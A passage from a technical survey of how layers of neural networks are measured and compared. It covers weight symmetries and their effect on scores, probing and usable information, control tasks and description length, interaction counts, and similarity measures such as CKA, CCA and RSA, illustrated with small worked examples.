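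Networks may have symmetries beyond the known ones. Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" symmetries in ReLU networks. In the simplest case, a single neuron with an incoming weight of 0 outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one version into the other. In experiments they cite, hidden symmetries were rarer in wide networks and more common in deep ones. In a related case, the next layer gives a neuron a weight of zero. The neuron's incoming weights can then take any value without affecting the network's output, but they still affect the layer's feature and hence its CID.

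### Comparable with respect to what?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes from symmetries of this kind that any quantity that changes when a network is rewritten without changing its function is a property of how the network is written down, not of the function. The paper sorts common quantities by the largest family of transformations that leaves each one unchanged. The exact rank of a set of features, which is the number of independent directions they span, is unchanged by any invertible linear map. Effective rank, which counts directions according to how much the features vary along them, is unchanged only by rotations and uniform scaling. The length of a feature is unchanged by rotations but not by scaling.

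CID behaves like effective rank. It depends on squared distances between features relative to a normaliser, so reordering, rotating or uniformly scaling the features does not change it. However, features in a ReLU network can also be scaled unequally without changing the network's behaviour, and this can change CID. The claim by Ma and colleagues that their scores allow fair comparisons without specific requirements on a network's parameters is therefore too strong.

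Scores can be compared only if we state which changes they ignore. A score should ignore every change that the architecture allows without altering the network's behaviour, but not so many others that it can no longer tell layers apart, as happens with mutual information.

### How unequal are the scales in practice?

One could object that nobody compares artificial rewrites, and that training produces one particular network whose channel scales are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that these are facts about the trained weights together with the procedure that produced them. Anyone making a more general claim must show that the result holds across training runs.

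Training limits the scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours channels whose incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. In the two-pixel example, the squared weights on either side of the first channel add up to 2 in the first version and about 16.1 in the third, so training with weight decay would push the third version towards the first. Batch normalization restricts scales more directly by subtracting each channel's average over a batch of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation, which cancels any positive factor on the incoming weights. But most implementations then multiply the channel by a learned gain, so a rewrite can still rescale the channel by changing this gain and undoing the change in the next layer.

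Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how unequal the scales are in eight public transformers. For pairs of weight matrices whose scales can be traded off against each other, Kim calculated the factors that would make the two matrices equally large. These ranged from 0.837 to 1.077. If the two channels in the example above differed by that much, CID would rise by only 0.03 nats, but concentration would change by 0.25. The normalisation reply is therefore fairly good for total CID in ordinary trained networks, provided that convolutional networks, which Kim did not test, are similar.

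Score changes without changes in behaviour are a greater concern for networks that engineers have processed after training. Some tools for quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, first even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers or move scale from activations into weights. Kim points out that these steps preserve the network's function and change only how it is represented. A CID comparison between an original network and its compressed version could therefore reflect these changes as well as any real loss from compression.

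Kim's main experiments show how much this can distort another measurement, the ranking of a network's parts by the size of their gradients. Engineers sometimes use this ranking to remove the lowest-ranked parts. Kim rescaled attention heads, the units through which a transformer combines information from different words, without changing the predictions. In 66 comparisons, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling. In the largest of 14 pruning comparisons, on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Gradients with respect to the input didn't change, because they depend only on the function. CID at the network's final output is unaffected for the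 same reason. The problem occurs only in hidden layers, which are the layers that a layer-by-layer comparison examines.

### Standardising the channels first

A simple fix is to divide each channel by its standard deviation over a dataset before computing the score. Godfrey and colleagues similarly divide each channel by its norm so that similarity scores are unaffected by the symmetries of ReLU. In the two-pixel example, the factors $a_1$ and $a_2$ cancel, so all four versions get the same CID and concentration.

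However, standardising gives a channel that barely varies, perhaps because it carries little except noise, the same weight in the budget as the channel that responds to the dog's face. It also removes real differences between networks. For example, a network that outputs $4x_1 + x_2$ relies on the first pixel four times as heavily as one that outputs $x_1 + x_2$, but if the two pixels vary equally across the dataset, standardising gives both networks a concentration of zero.

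Kim instead tried to repair gradient scores by balancing the scales before measuring, so that paired weights are equally large. In every comparison Kim ran, the rewritten networks then led to the same decisions as the originals. In the two-pixel example, balancing gives the network for $x_1 + x_2$ channel weights of 1 and 1, and the network for $4x_1 + x_2$ weights of 2 and 1, however either one was originally written. Their concentrations are 0 and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Splitting the factor of 4 equally between two layers is a convention, but it gives each function here a single value, and the two values differ. Balancing looks like a better starting point for CID than standardising, though it would need testing on real networks.

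### Which symmetries transformers have

Transformers have more symmetries than ReLU networks, and these symmetries differ between parts of the model. For each word, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Products of queries and keys determine how much each word's value counts. Only these products matter, so any invertible matrix can transform the queries without changing the head's output, as long as its inverse transforms the keys to compensate. The same is true of the values and the output weights applied to them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes the symmetries of each part.

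Swapping whole heads also preserves the network's output, but moving single numbers from one head to another changes it. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) includes a small check of this, with two heads of four numbers each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight numbers, only the 1,152 that kept each head's numbers together preserved the output.

Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a word's position. This removes most of the freedom, because a transformation must be compatible with all of these rotations. The remaining transformations rotate and scale the numbers in pairs. Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys, which ties their transformations together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for the number of free parameters. For a layer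 with 32 heads of width 128, the formulas give 524,288 without either feature and 1,024 with RoPE and eight groups of shared keys. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that its list of symmetries for attention with RoPE is complete.

The table shows where CID would be safe. Its last column follows because only reordering, rotation and uniform scaling leave CID unchanged.

| Where one reads the feature | Changes that preserve the output | Does CID ignore them? |
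|---|---|---|
| Inner layer with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Reordering | Yes |
| Inner layer with ReLU or SwiGLU, a gated design in Llama-style models | Reordering, separate scaling of each channel | Only reordering |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix per head | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotation and scaling of each pair of numbers | Only rotation |
| Values | Any invertible matrix per head | No |
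| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation of the whole stream | Yes |

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. RMSNorm divides this list by its overall size. Once its learned gains are folded into the neighbouring layers, the whole stream can be rotated without changing the network's behaviour, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. CID for a large language model is therefore better computed from features in the residual stream than from features inside an attention head.

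Yao and colleagues give a practical example of this risk within an attention head. KeyDiff, a method from 2025, saves memory by deleting stored keys according to the angles between them. Those angles can change without changing what the model computes, even with RoPE. KeyDiff could therefore delete different keys from two versions of a model that make identical predictions, and the two versions might then give different answers.

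## How can a later layer know more than an earlier one?

In the dog-and-cat network, the third layer receives the photograph only through the second layer's feature. Anyone who has the second layer's feature could run the third layer's calculation and learn everything that the third layer's feature reveals. The data processing inequality states this for any chain of this kind. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label, $Z_1$ the feature of one layer and $Z_2$ that of a later one, then

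$$I(X;Z_2) \le I(X;Z_1), \qquad I(Y;Z_2) \le I(Y;Z_1),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. Unless some connection bypasses the earlier layer, depth can only lose information.

Yet probes often do better on later layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probes' accuracy was 93.7% on the bottom layer, which represents each word separately, and 97.5% on the next layer.

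Part of this gain arises because ELMo's upper layers mix information from the rest of the sentence into each word's feature. The inequality allows this because it applies to the features of all the words together, not to the feature of a single word. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced every weight above the bottom layer with random numbers. Accuracy still rose from 91.3% to 95.7%, compared with 97.8% with trained weights, so about two thirds of the gain required no training of the upper layers. But probes also improve with depth in networks like the dog-and-cat one, where each feature covers the whole input.

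### Information that a simple predictor can use

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader who can undo any encoding. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a stated set of predictors, the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. Usable information is the reduction in loss that a feature $Z$ gives to the best predictor in the family:

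$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right].$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability the predictor $f$ assigns to the true label after receiving the feature, and $\varnothing$ means it receives nothing. A predictor's loss is 1 bit if it assigns the true label a probability of one half, and zero if it is certain and right. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it helps any reader who cannot break the code.

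The XOR problem shows how this works in a network. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and let the label be "same" or "different" depending on whether they match. The two inputs determine the label, so they carry 1 bit about it. A linear predictor computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability. The two "different" inputs get the scores $b + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $b - (w_1 - w_2)$, so weights that raise one score lower the other by the same amount. The same happens with the two "same" inputs. Because a wrong answer adds more loss than an equally confident right answer removes, the best predictor sets $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ to zero and gives each label a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the inputs, so the linearly usable information is zero.

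Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third number makes the whole bit linearly usable. The product is $+1$ when the inputs match and $-1$ when they don't. A linear predictor that gives it a weight of 5 has a loss of only 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The inputs already determine the product, so adding it provides no new information.

A small ReLU layer can do the same job with two neurons:

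$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

The sum of the layer's two features is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they don't. The layer maps both mismatched pairs to $(0,0)$, which makes them indistinguishable, so information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5. Linearly usable information about the label rises from 0 to 1 bit. A later layer can therefore lose information and still "know" more, if knowing means that a simple predictor can read the answer.

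Accuracy and usable information are different measures, so a probe could reach 75% accuracy at a layer with no linearly usable information. On the raw inputs, for example, a linear rule that outputs "same" only when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1 is right in three of the four cases.

Linearly usable information does well on coherency. It stays the same when the channels are rescaled unequally or put through any other invertible linear map, because the predictor's weights can compensate. It therefore passes the two-pixel test that CID fails. But many researchers penalize large weights in the probe, which makes the score depend on scale again. *LUMOS*, discussed below, standardizes the channels before fitting, which removes the effect of scaling each channel separately but not the effect of other linear maps.

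Layer width is harder to deal with. A linear predictor has 1,000 weights at the first layer of the dog-and-cat network and only 50 at the third. With 500 training photographs, a probe on the first layer can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of the family of predictors. The same amount of data can therefore give a less reliable estimate at the wider layer, even if the researcher tests the probe on new photographs.

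### Does the probe find the answer or learn it?

A probe can estimate the usable information in a layer, but a powerful probe's success may reveal little about the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a feature preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Their remedy was the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe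 with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made memorizing much easier. Shrinking it to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

Voita and Titov replied in 2020 with a different score, description length. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the features, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block with no help from the features. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on:

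$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(\text{labels in block } b \mid \text{features})}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the size of the first block, $B$ the number of blocks, and $q_{b-1}$ the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. A layer gets a short code if the probe learns quickly from few examples. Voita and Titov compared ELMo's two upper layers using a nonlinear probe:

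| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Accuracy, random tags | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Selectivity (points) | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Code length, real tags (thousand bits) | 96 | 115 |
| Code length, random tags (thousand bits) | 515 | 717 |

Accuracy is slightly higher with layer 1, but the order flipped when Voita and Titov changed the probe's random starting weights. Selectivity is higher with layer 2, as it was in Hewitt and Liang's own runs with a linear probe. The code is clearly shorter with layer 1. Without the features, the real tags would take about 5.2 million bits.

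The two scores disagree because they treat word identity differently. Hewitt and Liang suspect that layer 1 makes it easier to recognize the word itself, which helps with random tags but also with real ones, since most words have one usual part of speech. Description length counts this advantage, so it is the better measure of how easily a probe can get the part of speech by any route. Selectivity subtracts it, and so comes closer to measuring what the layer encodes beyond the word's identity. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity's assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since a random tag depends on the word's identity, which the layer does encode.

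Description length can depend on how it is computed. Voita and Titov computed it in two ways and report that the results agree, but their data contain an exception. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one method gave layer 2 a slightly longer code with trained weights than with random ones (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits), while the other gave it a shorter code with trained weights (55 against 65 thousand bits).

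### What probes find in large language models

Both remedies are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to features taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict which of these features lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Features from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a feature's position. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among features from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284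 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other probes test whether a model's features separate true statements from false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which a linear classifier, after some preprocessing, was right 94% of the time on features from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The classifier did worse on later layers, and the review concludes that the information there is either lost or no longer linearly separable.

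Nikolaou and colleagues proved that every layer of such a model retains the whole prompt, which helps to decide between these explanations. The truth of a simple statement depends only on the statement, and the feature at the last word still identifies it. They write that a failed probe on these models does not mean the information is missing. So the later layers of Llama must have made truth harder to read without losing it.

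Depth changes how the model arranges the information. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts and found that the two closest features in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the last. These are raw distances, so part of the increase may only reflect larger activations.

Truth probes also show why mutual information leaves out much of what people mean by knowledge. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" contains no evidence that it is true. A model has to supply the fact from its weights, and its layers combine that fact with the words. This processing does not change the mutual information between the statement and its truth, because mutual information assumes an ideal reader who already knows every fact. A linear predictor has only its training examples, so the layers can add a great deal of usable information.

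*LUMOS* (2026) uses a linear probe to define "knowledge retention". The probe classifies answers to questions as correct or incorrect, and the score is the average probability it gives to correct answers at the best layer, chosen on separate data. This measures what is easy to read from the model's features, whatever the model itself would answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that when such a probe fails, the features may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

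### Counting the patterns a classifier uses

A probe's accuracy does not show which parts of the input it relies on. Cheng and colleagues therefore count interactions, the joint patterns introduced earlier with the dog's eye, nose and mouth. For a set $S$ of image patches, the strength of an AND pattern is

$$I_{\text{and}}(S \mid x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the image with every patch outside $T$ masked, and $v$ is the network's score for the correct class, measured in log odds. For two patches this is the score with both visible, minus the scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. If the eye and the nose each raise the score from 0 to 1, but together raise it to 5, their interaction is $5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$. Cheng and colleagues also define OR patterns, which have an effect when any one of the patches is visible.

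A pattern counts as salient here if its strength exceeds 5% of the strongest pattern's. At their final output, three small image networks had about 21.8 salient patterns per image for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 45.6 for CIFAR-10. These counts are small compared with the 1,024 and 4,096 possible sets of patches, partly because the method splits the score between AND and OR patterns in whichever way gives the lowest total strength. The two counts also aren't comparable with each other. The MNIST count uses 10 patches from each of 100 images and the CIFAR-10 count uses 12 patches from each of 30 images, and the two extra patches allow four times as many sets.

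A hidden layer has no score for the correct class, so Cheng and colleagues train a linear classifier on each layer's features to do the network's own task, and compute interactions from that classifier's score. They compare each layer's interactions with those of the final output. They count an interaction as shared if it appears in both, as later forgotten if it appears only at the layer, and as yet to emerge if it appears only at the output.

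Most networks had acquired many of the final patterns by the middle layers, along with others that later layers dropped. In a ResNet-20, the late layers mainly discarded patterns that involved many patches. A VGG-11 and a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 built up their final patterns gradually, with few redundant ones. BERT and a smaller version of it, which classified film reviews, had few of the final patterns in their early layers. They gained the final patterns in the middle layers, along with many redundant ones, most of which they then dropped. Patterns with few patches were more often shared between separately trained networks and more stable when the researchers added noise.

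The patterns that emerge with depth are ones that a linear classifier could not use at the earlier layer, like the product in the XOR example. They cannot be new information about the photograph, because of the data processing inequality. In *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2021) describe a similar process in which later layers turn features of image regions that do not distinguish between classes into ones that do. They call the distinguishing regions knowledge points, which is a different definition from the one based on information discarding.

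Each layer gets its own classifier, so a "forgotten" pattern may be one that the classifier learned but the network never used. Cheng and colleagues say they chose a linear classifier to find out what a layer offers directly to the classification task. This is reasonable, but it means the count of patterns depends on the task. A classifier trained to recognize dog breeds would find other patterns in the same layer.

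The count also depends on what replaces a masked patch. Cheng and colleagues use the average value across images and acknowledge that this can introduce bias. The effect can be large, as in the XOR network. Suppose a classifier on its hidden layer gives "same" the log odds $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, and take the input $(+1,+1)$. If masking sets an input to its average, which is 0, the interaction between the two inputs is $1 - 0 - 0 + (-1) = 0$. If masking sets it to $-1$, the interaction is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. With the average as the baseline, the formula counts no joint pattern, even though neither input alone helps predict the label.

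### The middle layers of language models

If usable information can rise and fall with depth, the last layer isn't necessarily the best one to read. *Layer by Layer* tested this on 32 tasks that use a model's features to represent texts, such as sorting customer messages by intent or finding duplicate questions. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word, BERT, which fills in masked words, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. The last layer of a language model has to support word prediction, which may explain why its features work less well for other tasks.

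The paper also computed seven scores that need no labels. They include prompt entropy and effective rank, along with dataset entropy, which measures how widely features spread across texts instead of across the words of one text. Curvature measures how sharply the features turn from one word to the next. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME compare copies of a text with different typing errors and reward a layer for giving them similar features. The entropies use the formula

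$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the features' total squared length lies along their $i$-th main direction. The score is high if the features use many directions about equally.

All seven scores correlated with average task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, with DiME, curvature and InfoNCE correlating most strongly. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy correlated most strongly, so a researcher with a new model would not know in advance which score to trust. In Pythia, layers with lower entropy tended to do better, even though the paper's theory links higher entropy to more robust features. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and both its scores and its performance change smoothly with depth. Strong correlations arise easily under those conditions, so they are modest evidence that a score can pick the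 best layer.

Higher prompt entropy doesn't mean more knowledge. Replacing words with random ones raised prompt entropy in the early layers of Pythia, even though it turned the text into gibberish.

In four of the five vision transformers that the paper examined, accuracy in classifying photographs kept rising towards the last layer instead of peaking in the middle. The exception was AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Layer by Layer* concludes that this kind of training causes the peak. But that can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's middle layers also do better than its last one, and BERT is not trained to predict the next word.

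### What a difference between two layers means

The XOR network is small enough to compute every score exactly, which shows how differently they can describe the same step from the inputs to the hidden layer:

| Score | Inputs | Hidden layer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | The layer merged two inputs |
| Mutual information with the label | 1 bit | 1 bit | An ideal reader could find the label before and after |
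| Linearly usable information about the label | 0 bits | 1 bit | The layer did a calculation that a linear predictor cannot do |
| Interaction for the input $(+1,+1)$ | 0 | 0 or 4 | A classifier may now respond to the pair, depending on the masking baseline |
| Dataset entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | The features use two directions equally in both places |
| CID | Lowest possible | Lowest possible | Both features respond equally to the two inputs |

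Dataset entropy and CID, the two scores that use neither labels nor a probability for each input, do not change at this step. Linearly usable information reflects the step fully, but only because of the label chosen. If the task were to report $x_1$, the same score would fall from 1 bit to half a bit, since the hidden layer reveals $x_1$ only when the inputs match. Anyone claiming that one layer knows more than another therefore needs to name the task and the predictive family, or say that the claim concerns the input as a whole.

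*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probes measure what information is available, not what affects the output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested whether models use the information by deleting it from a layer and measuring the damage. Deleting the single direction that a probe had used left the information in place, because a new probe could still read it from other directions. Deleting the whole set of directions did remove it for linear probes, and the resulting damage showed that the models depended on it. But in every pretrained model tested, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe read best.

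## How are networks of different architectures compared?

The third layer of the dog-and-cat network has 50 neurons. The corresponding layer of a network with another design might have 80, and we don't know which of these, if any, plays the same role as neuron 7 in the first network. The two features are lists of different lengths with no matching between their entries, so we cannot subtract one from the other. But both networks process the same photographs, so measures of representational similarity compare how each network arranges them, or search for a mapping that aligns the two arrangements.

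### Two networks and four photographs

In the following invented example, a layer of network A has two neurons and a layer of network B has three. The numbers are centred, so each shows how far a neuron's output is above or below that neuron's average over the four photographs.

| Photograph | Feature in A | Feature in B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog on grass | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Short-haired dog on a sofa | (2, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |
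| Long-haired cat on a sofa | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| Short-haired cat on grass | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

A's first neuron responds to species and its second to coat. B's first two neurons respond to species and its third to the background. Let $F$ be the $4 \times 2$ table of A's features and $G$ the $4 \times 3$ table of B's.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts with the distances between photographs within each network. If $F_i$ is A's feature for photograph $i$, the squared distances are

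$$D^F_{ij} = \|F_i - F_j\|^2, \qquad D^G_{ij} = \|G_i - G_j\|^2.$$

Four photographs form six pairs, so each network has a list of six distances, however many neurons a layer has. In A, two animals of the same species are 4 apart, a dog and a cat with the same coat are 16 apart, and a dog and a cat with different coats are 20 apart. In B, the same pairs are 4, 12 and 8 apart. RSA is the correlation between the two lists, which is 0.72 here.

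Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) replaces distances with inner products. For each pair of photographs, we multiply the two features number by number and add up the results. This gives a table with four rows and four columns for each network, $FF^T$ and $GG^T$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables when each is read as one long list:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle FF^T, GG^T\rangle}{\|FF^T\|\,\|GG^T\|} = \frac{\|G^TF\|^2}{\|F^TF\|\,\|G^TG\|}.$$

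Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example, CKA is $128/(16.49 \times 8.94) = 0.87$. It would be 1 if the two tables were proportional and 0 if no neuron in A correlated with any neuron in B.

Procrustes distance lines the two arrangements up directly. We give A a third neuron that always outputs zero, scale both tables so that their squared entries sum to 1, and look for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that leaves the smallest mismatch:

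$$d = \min_Q \|\tilde F - \tilde G Q\|.$$

The best $Q$ matches A's species neuron with the direction that B's two species neurons share. The remaining distance $d$ is 0.73, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) uses $1-d$ as the similarity, which here is 0.27.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows more freedom. It finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, the first pair is species, with a correlation of 1. The second pair is coat in A and background in B, which are uncorrelated over these photographs, so the average correlation is 0.5.

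### What each measure ignores

The next table lists which changes to a feature leave each measure unchanged. One of the measures is linear regression, which scores how much of the variation in one network's neurons a linear function of the other network's neurons can explain.

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
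| RSA with Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | No | 0.72 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| Procrustes after scaling | Yes | Yes | No | 0.27 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Only in the predicting network | 0.80 for A from B, 0.67 for B from A |

The entry for RSA depends on the choice of distance. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes RSA as unaffected by rotation, but the paper measures distance as one minus the Pearson correlation between two features, which a rotation can change. In network A, the features of the two dogs, (2, 1) and (2, −1), have a Pearson correlation of 1 because the first number is larger in both. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (2.12, 0.71), which have a correlation of −1.

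CCA may seem to have the best row in the table. If a linear map changes a layer's feature, the weights of the next layer can undo the change, so a measure arguably should not react to it. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that no measure with this property can tell apart full-rank features that are at least as wide as the number of inputs. The simplest case has $n$ photographs and two layers with exactly $n$ neurons each. If $F$ and $G$ both have full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, then

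$$F\,(F^{-1}G) = G,$$

so the invertible map $F^{-1}G$ turns one table into the other. A measure $s$ that ignores such maps must therefore give $s(F,H) = s(G,H)$ for any third network $H$. This holds even if $F$ comes from a trained network and $G$ from an untrained one. With 500 photographs, the dog-and-cat network's first layer, which has 1,000 neurons, would run into this problem.

The small example comes close to this problem too. Centring removes one dimension, so responses to four photographs can span at most three independent directions, and B's neurons span two of them. If B's second neuron also responded to coat by just 0.01, B would span all three. Its CCA score with A would then rise from 0.5 to 1, and its score with every other network would also be 1. CKA would stay at 0.87. Using more photographs than neurons avoids the problem in principle, but Kornblith and colleagues point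 out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the whole training set has images.

They had another objection to ignoring all linear maps. Training itself is sensitive to the scale of different directions, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along those in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to agree on the directions of largest variation. CCA gives these directions no more weight than tiny ones, whereas CKA weights each direction by its variance:

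$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the main directions of variation in the two networks over the photographs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the amounts of variation along them. Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA because its value stays the same when a network's activations are rotated or uniformly scaled, but can change under other linear maps.

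This choice conflicts with coherency in ReLU networks, because rescaling each channel separately can change CKA without changing the network's behaviour. A measure that ignored both rotation and separate scaling would bring back the original problem. It would ignore every invertible linear map, since any such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a separate scaling of each direction, and another rotation or reflection.

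*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks are not guaranteed a CKA near 1 even if they compute exactly the same function. Duplicated neurons, like unequal scaling, can lower or raise the score. For example, B's second neuron is an exact copy of its first, so deleting it loses no information, and the next layer can compensate by doubling a weight. But the deletion lowers B's CKA with A from 0.87 to 0.69. This matters for comparisons between architectures because wide and narrow designs may well differ in how many near-copies they contain. *Contravariance Theory* also shows that CKA does reach 1 for matching networks once the freedom to rescale and duplicate neurons is removed.

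### Can a measure find the matching layer?

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with CCA and its variants. The measures differed much less on transformers whose layers all had the same width, where every measure did better than chance and one version of CCA was among the best.

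This test has a right answer only because the networks share a design. For networks with different designs, Kornblith and colleagues could only check whether CKA's results were plausible. When they compared networks of increasing depth, CKA suggested that the additional layers fit between the old ones, while the other measures showed no clear pattern. According to CKA, more than half of the layers in one very deep network were almost the same as the last. Probe accuracy supported this result, as it stopped rising less than halfway through the network. This is good evidence that CKA can detect redundant layers, but it comes from comparing layers within a single network.

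### Reconstructing one network's feature from another's

A single similarity score does not show which parts of two features agree. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, a paper from Quanshi Zhang's group, split a feature into a part that another network shares and a part that it doesn't. They train a small network $g$ to reconstruct the feature $x^*$ of one network from the feature $x$ of the other. With a single nonlinear step, the reconstruction is

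$$g(x) = \underbrace{W_0x}_{x^{(0)}} + \underbrace{p\,W_0\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1/2}W_1x\right)}_{x^{(1)}}.$$

The matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$ hold trained weights. $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ brings the intermediate numbers to a common scale, so that $p$ controls the size of the nonlinear part. Adding more steps gives terms $x^{(2)}$, $x^{(3)}$ and so on, each of which passes through one more ReLU. The target then splits into

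$$x^* = x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + \dots + x^{(K)} + x^{\Delta},$$

where $x^{\Delta}$ is whatever the reconstruction misses. Training minimizes

$$\|g(x) - x^*\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)}\right)^2.$$

The penalty on each $p^{(k)}$ pushes as much as possible into the linear part. Liang and colleagues call this part, $x^{(0)}$, the strictest kind of consistent knowledge, because it can be predicted linearly from the other network's feature.

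In the example with four photographs, a linear map from B recovers A's species neuron but not its coat neuron. The long-haired animals are the dog on grass and the cat on the sofa, so species and background together determine coat. A map with a ReLU step can compute this combination, as the hidden layer did in the XOR problem. The method could then count coat as shared knowledge, even though none of B's neurons responds to it. Flexible mappings therefore raise the same doubt as flexible probes.

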